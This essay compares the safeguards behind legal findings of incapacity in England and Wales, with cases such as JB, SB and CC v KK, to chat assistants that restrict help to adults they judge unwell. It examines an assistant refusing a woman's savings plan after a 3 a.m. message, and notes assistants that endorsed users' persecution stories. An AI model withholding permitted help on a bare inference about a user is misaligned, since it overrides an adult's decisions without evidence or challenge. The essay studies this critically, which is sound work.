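# Procedural safeguards behind findings of incapacity, and their absence in chat assistants

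## What an incapacity finding does and what a chat assistant does

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Adults normally choose their own medical treatment, spend their own money and live where they like, and people who disagree cannot overrule them. The law makes an exception for adults who cannot make the decision in question, for example because of dementia, a brain injury or a severe episode of mental illness. An incapacity finding is a judgment by a clinician, carer or court that a person cannot make the decision, and it lets someone else make it.

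Chat assistants, conversational programs that run on large language models, sometimes make a judgment that resembles a finding of incapacity. An assistant infers from a conversation that the user is unwell or not thinking clearly, and gives that user less help than another adult would get. Clinicians and courts work under procedural safeguards: a written record, evidence from relatives and others who know the person, a second opinion, review, and liability for error. An assistant usually has few of these.

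### The statutory test

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test of capacity in England and Wales. It requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes otherwise. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court decision, Lord Stephens placed the burden of proof on whoever asserts incapacity. That party has to show that incapacity is more likely than not, so the person keeps the decision if the evidence is evenly balanced. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help them. An unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. Lord Stephens wrote that a person with capacity has the right to choose unwisely and to suffer the consequences, and may gain some independence by learning from the mistake.

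Parliament could choose from three models that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had examined in the 1990s. Under an outcome approach, a decision is incompetent if it clashes with the assessor's values or with conventional wisdom. Under a status approach, capacity depends on a category such as age or diagnosis. The Act uses a functional approach, which examines how a particular person makes a particular decision. This choice matters for chat assistants because an outsider who can see only a strange plan, or only a diagnosis, has the kind of evidence the other two approaches would have used.

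The test has two parts, which a court must take in order. The court first considers whether the person is unable to make the decision. They are unable if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching a choice, or communicate the choice by any means. Any one of these inabilities is enough, but Parliament set the thresholds low. A person need only follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, and retain the information for a short time. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* treat inability to communicate as a residual category for rare conditions such as locked-in syndrome, and someone who can blink for yes or no falls outside it.

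Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, or of not deciding. This was the dispute in *JB*, where a 38-year-old autistic man understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy and infection, but did not grasp that a partner must be able to consent and must go on consenting. The Supreme Court held that this was part of the relevant information, and that consequences for other people count as well as consequences for the person deciding. Lord Stephens, drawing on the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, which professionals must have regard to, said that understanding matters more as the possible consequences get graver. He also said that courts should not demand a more refined analysis from someone with an impairment than people with full capacity ordinarily carry out. Many people with full capacity, for example, start businesses without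 reading a cash-flow forecast.

If the person is unable to decide, the court then considers the cause. The inability must result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the person's mind or brain, and Lord Stephens required a "clear causative nexus" between the two. The impairment can be temporary and can range from psychiatric illness to a toxic confusional state. A diagnosis does not settle either part of the test by itself. Under section 2, nobody can establish incapacity merely by pointing to a condition or an aspect of behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions.

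A finding of incapacity applies to one decision at one time. A person may be able to decide what to eat but not where to live, or may lose capacity in the evening and regain it by morning. In JB's case, the parties had already agreed that he could not make decisions about where he lived, his contact with others or his use of the internet and social media, but they still went to court over a further decision.

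An earlier case shows that a well-founded suspicion of incapacity can fall far short of a finding. In *Re SB (A Patient; Capacity to Consent to Termination)* (2013), the Court of Protection, which decides disputes about the capacity and best interests of adults in England and Wales, heard from a 37-year-old woman with bipolar disorder. She had wanted her pregnancy and had been careful to attend her scans. Then she stopped her medication, her family saw signs of relapse, and she began to seek an abortion. By the hearing she was in her 23rd week of pregnancy and detained in hospital under the Mental Health Act. Her treating psychiatrist told the court he was "100% clear" that she lacked capacity. An independent psychiatrist agreed, noting that she had stopped her medication, developed paranoid ideas about her husband and mother, and decided to have an abortion in close succession.

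The judge fully accepted the diagnosis but held that nobody had proved the woman lacked capacity. Paranoia might have coloured her view of her husband, but she gave other reasons. She did not want to be pregnant while detained, she worried about bringing up a child with a relapsing illness, and she felt suicidal at the prospect of continuing the pregnancy. The judgment has weaknesses as a guide to the test. The judge delivered it at eight in the evening with no time to prepare a written version, and disclaimed any intention of setting a precedent. The judge also relied partly on the fact that she had plainly made a decision, when the harder issue was whether she could weigh the information behind it. The point about her independent reasons is stronger, and the judge could reach it only because she came to court and answered questions.

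### What a finding changes

A finding of incapacity moves the decision to someone else. In everyday care that is usually the person giving the care. Under section 5 of the Act, a carer or clinician must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity. If they then reasonably believe that the person does, and that what they are doing is in the person's best interests, they are protected from liability as if the person had capacity and had consented. An attorney whom the person appointed in advance can take welfare decisions only once the person lacks capacity, or the attorney reasonably believes so. In a dispute the Court of Protection decides, and in *SB* the judge stressed that a court may not weigh a woman's best interests until it has found that she lacks capacity.

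Whoever decides for the person has limited authority. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, consult carers and relatives where practicable, consider whether the person is likely to regain the ability to decide, and look for a less restrictive way of achieving the same purpose. They may use restraint only where they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent harm, and in proportion to that harm. They remain liable for negligence. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* lists marriage, civil partnership, sexual relationships, adoption and voting as decisions that nobody can make on the person's behalf.

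A carer may spend cash in the person's possession on their care, but the Explanatory Notes state that this does not give the carer access to the person's bank account. The bank owes its duties to its customer until someone takes a formal step, such as registering a power of attorney or getting a court order. A person who signs a contract without the capacity to do so can generally get out of it only if the other party knew, or must be taken to have known, of the incapacity.

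A person found to lack capacity can still have a say. In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court held that someone who lacks capacity to decide where to live may still give "valid consent" to confinement there, for the purposes of the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights, according to its *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). They need only a basic awareness of their living arrangements and some way of showing whether they are happy with them. The judgment, as reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026), adds that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling concerns confinement only. The Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, told providers in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that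 the requirements of the 2005 Act had not changed and that "valid consent" in this sense is not consent to care or treatment.

### Correctness, power and authority

Because section 5 depends on reasonable belief, a carer can be wrong about a patient and still act lawfully. Whether a judgment is correct, whether its maker was entitled to act on it, and whether its maker has the power to enforce it are therefore separate questions. Authority here means a right to decide for another person, and someone can be correct or able to enforce a decision without having that right.

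Suppose a daughter correctly sees that her father no longer understands his finances, and she knows his banking password. She still has no authority over the account until she takes one of the formal steps. The hospital in *SB* was in much the same position. Its doctors were sure of their opinion, and it had the patient in its custody. The legal limit of 24 weeks for the abortion she wanted was only days away, so delay alone would have prevented it. The hospital went to court because its doctors' certainty and its control over her movements did not give it the right to make her decision.

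Arguments about chat assistants often confuse being correct about a user, having power over her, and having the right to decide for her. "She was obviously ill" is a claim about correctness. "The company can configure its product as it likes" is mostly a claim about power, and perhaps also about the company's own freedom. A person could accept both claims and still doubt that anyone had acquired a right to decide for her.

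### Restricting judgments

A restricting judgment is a decision by an assistant or its provider to limit what an adult user gets because of an inference about that user's state, not just because of the request. The limit might be a refusal, a deliberately less complete answer or the end of the conversation.

One can tell a restricting judgment from a content rule by holding the request fixed and changing the user. An assistant that refuses to give anyone instructions for making a nerve agent is applying a content rule, and its refusal is not a judgment about the person who asked. An assistant that drafts a business plan for one adult but refuses the same plan to another who has mentioned not sleeping has made a restricting judgment.

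Advice is different because the user can ignore it. If the assistant writes the plan and adds that it is better to sleep before making a large transfer, the warning may be wrong or condescending, but the user has the plan. Assistants often combine advice with a refusal, and the refusal is still a restricting judgment about the help withheld.

An assistant may classify a user as distressed, deluded or "vulnerable", but none of those labels establishes that the person cannot understand or weigh a particular choice. Such labels are easy to produce in bulk. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude and found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300, or some 5,000 conversations. The researchers were measuring vulnerability and did not restrict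 anybody. Privacy limits confined them to single transcripts, so they could seldom observe what users valued or did afterwards. An assistant in the middle of a chat often has no more information than they did.

Sharma and colleagues found that some assistants had endorsed users' persecution stories, and some had written personal messages that users sent and then regretted. Users rated conversations with this sort of potential for harm more favorably than average, so giving people what they ask for is not always harmless. But Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that replaces the user's value judgments with its own, even with good intentions, risks disempowering that user.

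### The woman at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chat assistant at 3 a.m. that she has stopped taking lithium, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to steady mood in bipolar disorder. She has hardly slept, and she wants help moving her savings into a business this week. The assistant declines and suggests that she see a doctor.

The worry is reasonable, because a person who comes off lithium, stops sleeping and conceives an urgent and expensive project may be entering a manic episode, and people in such episodes can spend money they later badly miss. But the assistant has only a few lines of text. Her psychiatrist may be changing her medication, or a new baby may be keeping her awake, and she may have planned the business for two years with a partner who is waiting for her share. The assistant has not asked what she understands about losing the money, so it has no evidence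 on whether she can weigh that risk, and under the 2005 Act she would still be presumed to have capacity. Her ability to decide may also improve or worsen before her deadline at the end of the week. In *SB*, two psychiatrists who knew the patient's history and saw the same suspicious sequence of events concluded that she lacked capacity, but the judge listened to her and found that she had it.

The assistant controls its own output but has no power over her savings. She could open her bank's app or another assistant within a minute, so the refusal may be trivial. But she may rely on the assistant for paperwork she finds hard, or one discouraging reply may be enough to make her drop the plan. How much the refusal affects her depends on facts about her that the assistant does not have.

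The Act gives no obvious help on the question of authority. Section 5 protects people who, in the course of care, do things that would otherwise need the person's consent, but an assistant needs nobody's consent to decline to write a plan. Readers could take this to mean either that the assistant has no authority over the user or that it never needed any.

Views differ on whether an assistant that makes a restricting judgment like this one can claim authority comparable to that of an incapacity finding. Some say it cannot, because a right to decide for another adult depends on fair procedure and the assistant has followed none. Others reply that the assistant claims no authority, since it withholds only its own help and leaves her free to act. A third view is that safeguards should be proportionate to the restriction, so a refusal she can get round in a minute needs very few. People who look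 mainly to results think procedure matters less than whether such judgments are accurate and leave users better off. The most demanding view is that assistants may restrict adults in this way only if users have safeguards equivalent to those around a human finding, including a recorded reason, a means of challenge and someone who answers for mistakes.

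## How clinicians must support an incapacity finding

A psychiatrist who met the woman with the savings plan might well share the assistant's suspicion, but could not treat that suspicion as a finding of incapacity. The psychiatrist would have to prepare for and carry out an assessment, hear from people who know the patient, and write down the reasons for the finding. The psychiatrist would sometimes also need another doctor's opinion, and would be accountable for the consequences.

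Most of the practical detail is in the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, in force since 2007. Ministers consulted on a replacement in 2022 but never brought it in. In October 2025 they announced another consultation, which is supposed to lead to a final Code. The barristers Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) wrote in *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* that the consultation's scope and timetable were unclear. They publish an unofficial list of the Code's outdated passages and advise professionals to follow the courts wherever a judgment contradicts the Code. The most important contradiction concerns the order of the test. The Code starts with the impairment and then considers the person's ability to decide, whereas the Supreme Court in *JB* put ability first. The order matters because an assessor who begins with a diagnosis can easily read every later answer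 as a symptom of it.

### Preparing for the assessment

The person who assesses capacity is often the person proposing the treatment or care. trix's *The Mental Capacity Assessment*, a practice guide for care staff, gives the examples of a dentist who assesses whether a patient can consent to a filling and a social worker who assesses whether someone can decide where to live. This arrangement makes sense because an assessor has to understand the decision, but a dentist with a patient in the chair also has a reason to want a quick answer.

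A professional needs grounds before assessing anyone's capacity. RDaSH's *Mental Capacity Act (2005) policy*, which governs staff at an NHS trust covering Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, does not treat any assessment as neutral, because people can find it intrusive. It also requires staff to be able to justify not assessing someone when there was a proper reason to doubt their capacity.

The assessor then names the decision being assessed. RDaSH tells its staff that the statement "P lacks capacity" is meaningless in law until they say what P cannot decide. The trix guide advises assessors to word the question in the record as whether Mr Jones is able to decide where to live, not whether he lacks the capacity to decide it. Naming the decision stops an assessor from treating one worrying choice as proof that the person lacks capacity in general.

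Next, the assessor gives the person the relevant information before testing whether they understand it. Otherwise the assessor may mistake ignorance for inability, since a patient who has not been told the risks of an operation will fail to describe them, however sound their mind. Under the Code, the assessor should explain the information in a form that suits the person, wait a few minutes and ask for a rough account of it. Yes-or-no questions are not enough, because people often agree with a professional out of politeness. An assessor who relies on good manners and fluent speech as evidence of capacity may also miss a real incapacity, which can be as harmful as wrongly finding one.

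The assessor must also offer practical help before concluding that the person cannot decide. The trix guide describes Shelby, a 16-year-old with autism who has nine months to choose where to live after residential school. Her assessor plans the explanation with a speech and language therapist, spreads it over several months and arranges visits to possible homes. Few assessors have nine months, but most can choose a better time of day or a quieter room. The Code advises seeing people when they are best able to decide. The trix guide recommends that the assessor consider waiting if the decision is not urgent and the person's ability to decide comes and goes, as it can in mania. These steps protect people from being found incapable because they were assessed at a bad time or given a poor explanation.

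In a 2025 case cited by Ruck Keene and colleagues, Mr Justice Cobb considered a person who could decide well only inside a continuous and practically compulsory framework of protection and restriction. He thought such decisions lacked the self-determination that capacity involves. Support should therefore improve the person's own decision, and an assessor should be wary of calling someone capable when their good decisions depend mainly on other people's controls.

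Some people do not want an assessment, and nobody may force them to have one. Ruck Keene and colleagues point out that describing such a person as "refusing" blames them when the problem may lie with the assessor. They draw on Mr Justice Poole's judgment in *AMDC v AG* (2020), under which an expert who cannot engage the person need not go through every question if that would be futile or upsetting. The expert should still record the attempts to engage the person and the alternatives tried, and may ask others how to approach the person differently.

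### Writing down the reasons

A carer who helps someone wash or choose lunch does not need to make a formal record of capacity, although the Code describes it as good practice for paid carers to note the steps they take. But under the Code, a doctor who proposes treatment should assess the patient's capacity to consent and record the result in the clinical notes, and a solicitor should assess a client's capacity and record the result on the client's file.

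A useful record shows how the assessor got from the evidence to the conclusion. RDaSH staff describe the information the person needed to understand, the help they gave and the evidence for their view. The trix guide asks assessors to explain exactly how the impairment makes the person unable to decide. "She has bipolar disorder and wants to spend her savings" leaves out this explanation. The assessor could provide it by writing "She could repeat the risk of losing the money, but said that losing it was impossible because she had been chosen to succeed" and explaining why this belief comes from the illness.

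Clinicians say that a patient lacks "insight" when she does not accept that she is ill, often without linking this to the decision she has to make. RDaSH warns that she may still have capacity, so staff who rely on insight must record what they mean by it and how it affects the decision.

A good record matters because anyone who asserts incapacity in court must show that it is more likely than not. Carers making everyday decisions need only a reasonable belief that the person lacks capacity, but they must have objective reasons for it.

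People who ask the Court of Protection to act for someone usually have to supply a COP3 form, on which a doctor, social worker or other qualified assessor reports on the person's capacity. The assessor identifies the decision, the impairment and the particular information that the person cannot understand, retain or weigh, and gives evidence for each opinion. The form also covers the help the assessor offered, the person's own views and the prospect of recovery. As a check on bias, the assessor must say whether anyone is known to disagree, and whether the assessor or the assessor's family or friends have an interest in the matter.

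In *TDB v London Borough of Haringey* (2026), the council was assessing the care needs of a man known as T, but there was no assessment of his capacity. The first judge saw no cause for concern about his capacity and held that the council could rely on the presumption that adults have it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, an appropriately qualified professional must assess it before the council completes its assessment of the person's needs.

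Lord Justice Baker reasoned that a council has to respect a refusal of a needs assessment only if the person has the capacity to refuse, and that the person's capacity also affects whom the council must involve. He found the charity Mind's evidence of poor practice concerning. He accepted that his ruling might mean more work and cost for councils, but thought it would produce more accurate assessments. RDaSH tells its staff that the Code is guidance, which they may leave aside if they have good reasons, but he held that social workers carrying out these assessments must comply with it, and he named four paragraphs in particular.

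*TDB* shows that the presumption of capacity can become an excuse. RDaSH gives its staff an example of an entry that records a legal rule and nothing about the patient, which it says would be "simply inadequate" where the risks are serious: "as there is a presumption of capacity, the decision was the person's choice".

Recording the reasons for a finding commits the assessor to them before anyone knows the outcome. A relative, a colleague or a judge can then compare those reasons with other evidence. A careless assessor can still write a tidy account of a poor interview, so a record does not make the judgment correct.

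### Collateral information

One interview gives an assessor little idea of how a person usually behaves. Someone who talks fast, for example, may always have done so. The trix guide describes people who give sound answers in conversation but repeatedly fail to act on them, sometimes at serious risk to themselves. Professionals call this a problem of executive capacity, and according to the guide, a single assessment is unlikely to reveal it. Relatives, carers and old records can supply further evidence, called collateral information.

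The law treats evidence from relatives and close friends differently before and after a finding of incapacity. Before a finding, the Code advises assessors to ask them for background, such as the person's past behaviour and the kinds of decision the person can make now. Assessors must not let what the relatives want for the person influence the result. The trix guide recommends considering other people's views on the person's ability and the basis for those views. For example, a relative's statement that "he's not himself" is weak evidence until the relative explains what has changed.

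After a finding of incapacity, section 4(7) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires whoever decides what is in the person's best interests to take other people's views into account, where it is practicable and appropriate to consult them. These people are anyone the person has named for this purpose, anyone caring for the person or interested in their welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy. The decision-maker asks them particularly about the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Consultation guards against professionals following their own preferences instead of what the person would have wanted.

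Under section 4, a decision-maker's reasonable belief that an act is in the person's best interests is enough only if they have first complied with the section's other requirements. A doctor who could easily have telephoned the patient's sister, and had no good reason not to, cannot rely on a sincere belief about what the patient would have wanted.

Relatives often have interests of their own. They may stand to inherit, or be exhausted and hope that a care home will take over. In *SB*, the woman had become suspicious of her husband and mother, two of the people closest to her. An invented case in the Code shows how badly an assessor could go wrong by trusting the closest person. Ms Ledger, a young woman with learning disabilities, has begun a relationship with a much older man who wants her to move in with him. There are rumours that he has been violent and has taken her bankbook. Her support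 staff arrange for a clinical psychologist to assess her.

No rule removes this risk, but an assessor can ask relatives for events and dates before asking for their recommendations, and can compare several accounts. If there is nobody suitable to consult about major medical treatment or a move, an Independent Mental Capacity Advocate must be consulted. This is a trained person from outside the family and the care team.

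Gathering collateral information also reduces the patient's privacy to some extent. Professionals must generally ask the patient before revealing anything, even to close relatives, though the law sometimes allows disclosure without consent, for example to prevent harm. People who lack capacity still have a right to keep their affairs private, so the Code advises professionals not to share everything with everyone they consult.

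### Second opinions

A second opinion is usually optional under the 2005 Act. The Code suggests that an assessor may need professional help when a decision is complicated or has serious consequences, when relatives and professionals disagree, or when the person rejects a finding of incapacity. It also lists a conflict of interest between the assessor and the person, and a pattern of decisions that put the person at risk. In another of the Code's invented cases, Mr Elliott, who is 87, breaks his leg and becomes confused in hospital. His daughter had found two months earlier that he could decide to stay at home. The staff now doubt that he can, so they refer him to a specialist in old age psychiatry before reaching their own conclusion.

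A person who disagrees with a finding should first ask the assessor for reasons and objective evidence. The Code then suggests getting an opinion from an independent professional and, if that does not resolve the disagreement, applying to court.

Under mental health law, doctors may medicate detained patients for a mental disorder without their consent, even if the patients have the capacity to refuse. After three months, however, the treating clinician needs either consent from a patient with capacity or a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor. In England, the Care Quality Commission appoints these doctors. They check the treatment as well as the patient's capacity, so the certificate is not the same as an incapacity finding.

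The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) strengthens this check, at least on paper. Parliament has shortened the three-month period to two months for patients who lack capacity. If a patient with capacity refuses medication, clinicians will need a certificate from the start, unless the treatment is urgent. They will also need a "compelling reason" to give it. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a compelling reason exists if the patient has also refused every suitable alternative, or if there are none, so a patient who refuses all medication would meet the test. The second doctor must still certify that the treatment is appropriate, and that the treating clinician considered the alternatives and the patient's wishes. The second doctor must first consult a nurse and another professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor.

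These changes have not yet taken effect. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the few sections that took effect in February 2026, and they concern other matters. The site gave no timetable for the rest. In *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, Dalley, Woods and Crackett told charities in July 2026 to expect phased implementation over ten years.

The appointed doctor may not be the patient's responsible clinician or the person in charge of the treatment. A treating team tends to share a theory of the patient, so a second doctor who reads only the team's notes and speaks only to its members may repeat its mistake with more authority. The second doctor's agreement is informative only if that doctor could have disagreed. The blog Critical Psychiatry (2025) argues that appointed doctors do not meet this standard and calls for replacing them with a "truly independent"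 second opinion. This objection would be strong if appointed doctors almost never refused a certificate, but weaker if they often changed the treatment. Independence also has limits. In *SB*, the independent psychiatrist agreed with the treating one that the woman lacked capacity, but the judge found that she had it.

Parliament has also made an exception for cases where an independent doctor cannot arrive in time. In exceptional circumstances, the treating clinician will be able to certify life-saving electroconvulsive therapy herself, but only until the regulator appoints someone else. The hospital must report each use of the exception to the regulator, which must publish how often it happens.

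### Answering for mistakes

Clinicians also have legal reasons to take these steps. Touching a patient without consent is normally battery, and keeping someone in a room can be false imprisonment. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* removes that liability for a clinician who has taken the reasonable steps and holds the reasonable beliefs that it requires. According to the Act's Explanatory Notes, someone who takes another person's unwanted clothes to a charity shop without consent could in principle be sued for trespass to goods or even prosecuted for theft. Section 5 protects a carer who does this for a person unable to consent, if it is part of caring for them and in their best interests.

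Under these conditions, protection depends more on careful procedure than on correct results. A psychiatrist who guesses may have no protection even if she is right about the illness, because she took no reasonable steps. Patients whom a careful assessor wrongly finds incapable can challenge the finding, but they may have no claim for what the assessor did in the meantime.

Section 5 does not protect carers from liability for negligence. According to the Explanatory Notes, this is because the section puts the carer in the position of someone who has consent, and consent is not a defence to negligence. A surgeon who operates carelessly is therefore as liable to a patient without capacity as to one who consented. Gross negligence that kills can lead to a conviction for manslaughter.

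Doctors and nurses also answer to professional regulators, the General Medical Council and the Nursing and Midwifery Council. Disciplinary panels can restrict, suspend or end a clinician's right to practise. Patients can complain without showing a financial loss, so for many people a complaint is a more realistic route than a lawsuit. The Care Quality Commission assesses organisations, and in June 2026 it told providers that it would continue to check whether they met the requirements of the 2005 Act. Since 6 April 2026, certain private care providers delivering aftercare under mental health law have also had to respect patients' human rights as public bodies must, according to Hempsons' *Additional sections of the Mental Health Act 2025 are now in force* (2026).

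Section 44 makes ill-treatment or wilful neglect a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who has the care of a person who lacks capacity, or whom they reasonably believe to lack it, and to attorneys and court-appointed deputies. Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s44* describes the case of Dunn, a care home manager convicted on four counts against three victims at the home. An honest mistake about somebody's capacity is not an offence under this section. But a carer who ill-treats or wilfully neglects a resident they reasonably believe to lack capacity can still be convicted if the resident turns out to have had it.

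### Assessing the woman with the savings plan

Suppose the woman's husband rings her community mental health team the next morning because he wants to stop the transfer, and he asks her psychiatrist whether she has the capacity to make it. The psychiatrist can listen to him but would normally need the woman's permission before telling him anything. Under the Code, professionals should never give an opinion on capacity without a proper examination, so the psychiatrist would have to see the woman and could not rely on her husband's account of a late-night chat.

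The stopped lithium, the lost sleep and the urgent transfer give the psychiatrist reason to assess the woman's capacity. The psychiatrist records the question as whether the woman can decide to put these savings into this business this week. Whether the woman is manic is a separate question, and it is not the psychiatrist's role to judge the business. To explain the consequences, she asks how much money is involved, what would remain and whether the woman could get any of it back, and she asks to see the plan and the bank statements. She also asks who set the deadline. If the business partner can wait a fortnight, the woman may be able to decide for herself after some sleep.

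The psychiatrist arranges the meeting for the afternoon and plans another before the end of the week. She explains the main risk, that the woman could lose all the money, and asks her to describe it in her own words. She asks what the woman would live on if the business failed, and what she would say to a friend with the same plan. Clear, quick answers do not prove capacity, since a person in a manic episode may list every risk and give none of them any weight. The Code also gives an example in which doubts about a plan do not prove incapacity. Mr Garvey, a 40-year-old with a history of mental health problems, wants to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and travel around Scotland for six months. His nurse worries about his treatment while he is away, but he understands her worries and wants the break, so the decision is his.

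The woman's records may lead the psychiatrist to a different conclusion. They may show that another doctor agreed to the change in medication and planned it over several months, or that she spent a large sum during an earlier episode and regretted it. A blood test can show how much lithium she is still taking. She may also have written a statement when she was well, asking people to make her wait before spending money if she stops sleeping. The statement would not prove that she lacks capacity now, but if the psychiatrist found that she did, whoever decided for her would have to consider it.

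With the woman's agreement, the psychiatrist speaks to her husband and to the business partner. Both have an interest in the finding, since the husband may want to protect joint savings and the partner needs the money. The psychiatrist asks the husband what happened before the last episode and when he noticed a change, and asks the partner when planning for the business began. If both say the plan is two years old, the psychiatrist has less reason to see it as a symptom.

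If the psychiatrist finds incapacity, she has to explain in her notes how the illness prevents the woman from weighing the risk of losing the money. The finding alone doesn't give the psychiatrist or the husband control of the account. If the woman objects, a psychiatrist from outside the team should see her, preferably before reading the first opinion. If the woman has capacity, the psychiatrist can advise her to wait, but she can still make the transfer.

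An assistant could do part of this work. It could set out the risk, ask the woman to explain it back and ask who set the deadline, and the saved conversation would be a fuller record than most clinical notes. But it would depend on her for almost every fact. It could not check that a doctor had planned the change in medication, hear from the husband about the last episode, or order a blood test. It would not learn whether she seemed different after a night's sleep unless she came back.

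## Independent review by courts and outside assessors

Suppose the psychiatrist finds that the woman with the savings plan cannot weigh the risk of losing her money, and the woman disagrees. A second psychiatrist may agree with the first. The woman can still turn to the Court of Protection, where a judge can hear from the doctors, her husband and the woman herself, and may reach a different answer. People confined in a hospital or care home have a further protection, because outside assessors must examine the arrangements even if no one complains.

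### How a case reaches the Court of Protection

Under section 50 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone who lacks capacity, or is alleged to lack it, can apply to the court without permission, so the woman could do so. Most other people need permission if the dispute is about care or residence, and the judge will consider their connection with the person and how the application would benefit the person. According to the Act's Explanatory Notes, the permission requirement is meant to spare the person unnecessary distress. The court's rules generally don't require permission for disputes about money, so the woman's husband could apply without waiting for it.

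He would not have to wait for a full hearing. Section 48 allows a judge to make an interim order if there is reason to believe that the person lacks capacity and it is in their best interests to act without delay. A judge could use this power to pause the woman's transfer for a few days. The court can restrict an adult on something close to suspicion, but a judge, rather than the person who had the suspicion, makes the order, and it lasts only until the court can examine the matter properly.

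Lawyers call the person at the centre of a Court of Protection case "P". In *Facilitating P's "effective participation" in their Court of Protection case*, the solicitors TV Edwards explain that the judge must consider in every case how to secure P's participation. The judge can make P a party with lawyers, appoint a representative, or arrange for P to speak to the judge or send a message through someone else. Under *The Court of Protection Rules 2017*, P must also be told about these directions and any appointment on P's behalf.

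Someone who cannot conduct a court case needs a litigation friend, who instructs the lawyers. This may be a relative, or the Official Solicitor, a public official who acts when nobody else suitable is available. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *PD 1A Participation of P* (2017), the person whose capacity is in question (P) becomes a party only when a litigation friend takes up the role, or when the judge appoints a specially accredited lawyer who can act without one. A litigation friend has to consider P's best interests as well as P's wishes, so a woman who insists that she has capacity may have a representative who doubts it. This is a good reason for the judge to hear from her directly.

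### Why the judge decides and not the expert

The judge usually has a report from an independent expert, evidence from the clinicians and social workers involved, and often evidence from family and friends. Mr Justice Baker (2011), in *PH v A Local Authority*, expected the independent expert's opinion to be very important, but thought that evidence from professionals who had treated the person could matter just as much or more. He was also wary of relying on those professionals, because people who look after a vulnerable adult may be drawn towards whichever answer protects her, and so fail to assess her capacity with detachment. Baker borrowed this idea from an earlier judgment about child protection, and warned that judges could make the same mistake.

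A judge can compare an expert's opinion with all of the evidence, only part of which the expert sees. The expert also has no special authority on how much understanding the law requires. In *PH*, a leading specialist in Huntington's disease gave independent evidence about PH, a man with the disease. The specialist told the court that PH understood some but not all of his care needs, and accepted that the court had to decide whether this was enough.

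### *CC v KK*: a finding of capacity against the professionals

A year later Baker heard *CC v KK* (2012), in which every professional gave the same opinion. KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. After her husband died, she moved to a rented bungalow. According to *an englishwoman's home is her castle (unless she is 82)*, a post on the blog Suesspicious Minds, she went into hospital after a fall, disoriented and muddled, and a psychiatrist there concluded that she lacked capacity. She moved to a nursing home in July 2010, improved, and returned to the bungalow that October.

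KK used the emergency lifeline in her bungalow 1,097 times between January and July 2011. The council moved her back to the nursing home and on 12 August authorised the home to confine her. She challenged the authorisation on 2 September. Staff began taking her on trial visits to the bungalow in November, and by the hearing in May 2012 she was going there every day. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved still thought that she could not decide where to live, citing the lifeline calls and her failure to eat and drink properly.

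KK gave evidence in writing and in person, which is unusual. She told Baker about her porcelain dolls and the model village she was building. She knew the way home crossed a bridge, though she got its name wrong, and she said the journey took a good half hour, depending on the traffic. She expected to need four visits a day from two carers. She admitted her use of the lifeline had been silly and said she had been nervous. When a lawyer asked what would happen if she fell, she replied, "If I die on the floor, I die on the floor." She said she would rather die in her own bungalow.

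Baker found that the council had not proved that KK lacked capacity. He mainly criticised how the professionals had put the choice to her. Nobody had given her full details of the care she might receive at home, so they had tested her on a choice between the nursing home and a bungalow with little or no support. They should have asked her to compare the nursing home with living in the bungalow with all practicable support.

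He then went through the council's evidence. The council had not properly considered using written reminders or night sitters to reduce the lifeline calls. In any case, he thought, ringing an emergency service at night to have somebody to talk to does not show an inability to decide where to live. KK had refused some home visits in bad weather because she feared the path would be slippery, and the judge took this as clear evidence that she could weigh a risk. In his view, her answer about dying on the floor showed that she had considered the danger of falling and given it less weight than the professionals did.

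Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, writing in *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), count the case among the relatively few in which a judge has disagreed with unanimous professional evidence. They suggest that the result might have been very different if KK had not testified. The judgment does not prove that earlier assessors were wrong, because Baker decided only whether KK had capacity at the hearing, after months of visits home. KK challenged the authorisation in September 2011 but did not receive judgment until late July 2012.

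As in *SB*, the finding of capacity ended the court's power to choose for KK. Even if Baker had thought the bungalow was a terrible idea, he would have had no right to keep KK out of it.

Judges can also disagree with an expert who thinks the person has capacity. PH, the man with Huntington's disease, was 49 when his partner drove him to a specialist care home in November 2010, pretending that the visit was temporary, and left him there. The independent expert interviewed him for about 90 minutes and concluded that he could decide where to live. PH's own doctors and social worker disagreed. As 39 Essex Chambers report, Baker heard all of them over two days and found that PH lacked capacity. In *PH* he sided with people who had watched the patient for months against an expert who had met him once, while in *KK* he found the people who knew her best too anxious about her safety. Both independent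 experts and people who know the person well can be wrong, so a judge has to examine the evidence of both.

### Why European law requires outside checks

The European Court of Human Rights has explained why good doctors are not a sufficient safeguard. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people "of unsound mind", but only under a procedure laid down by law and with speedy review by a court.

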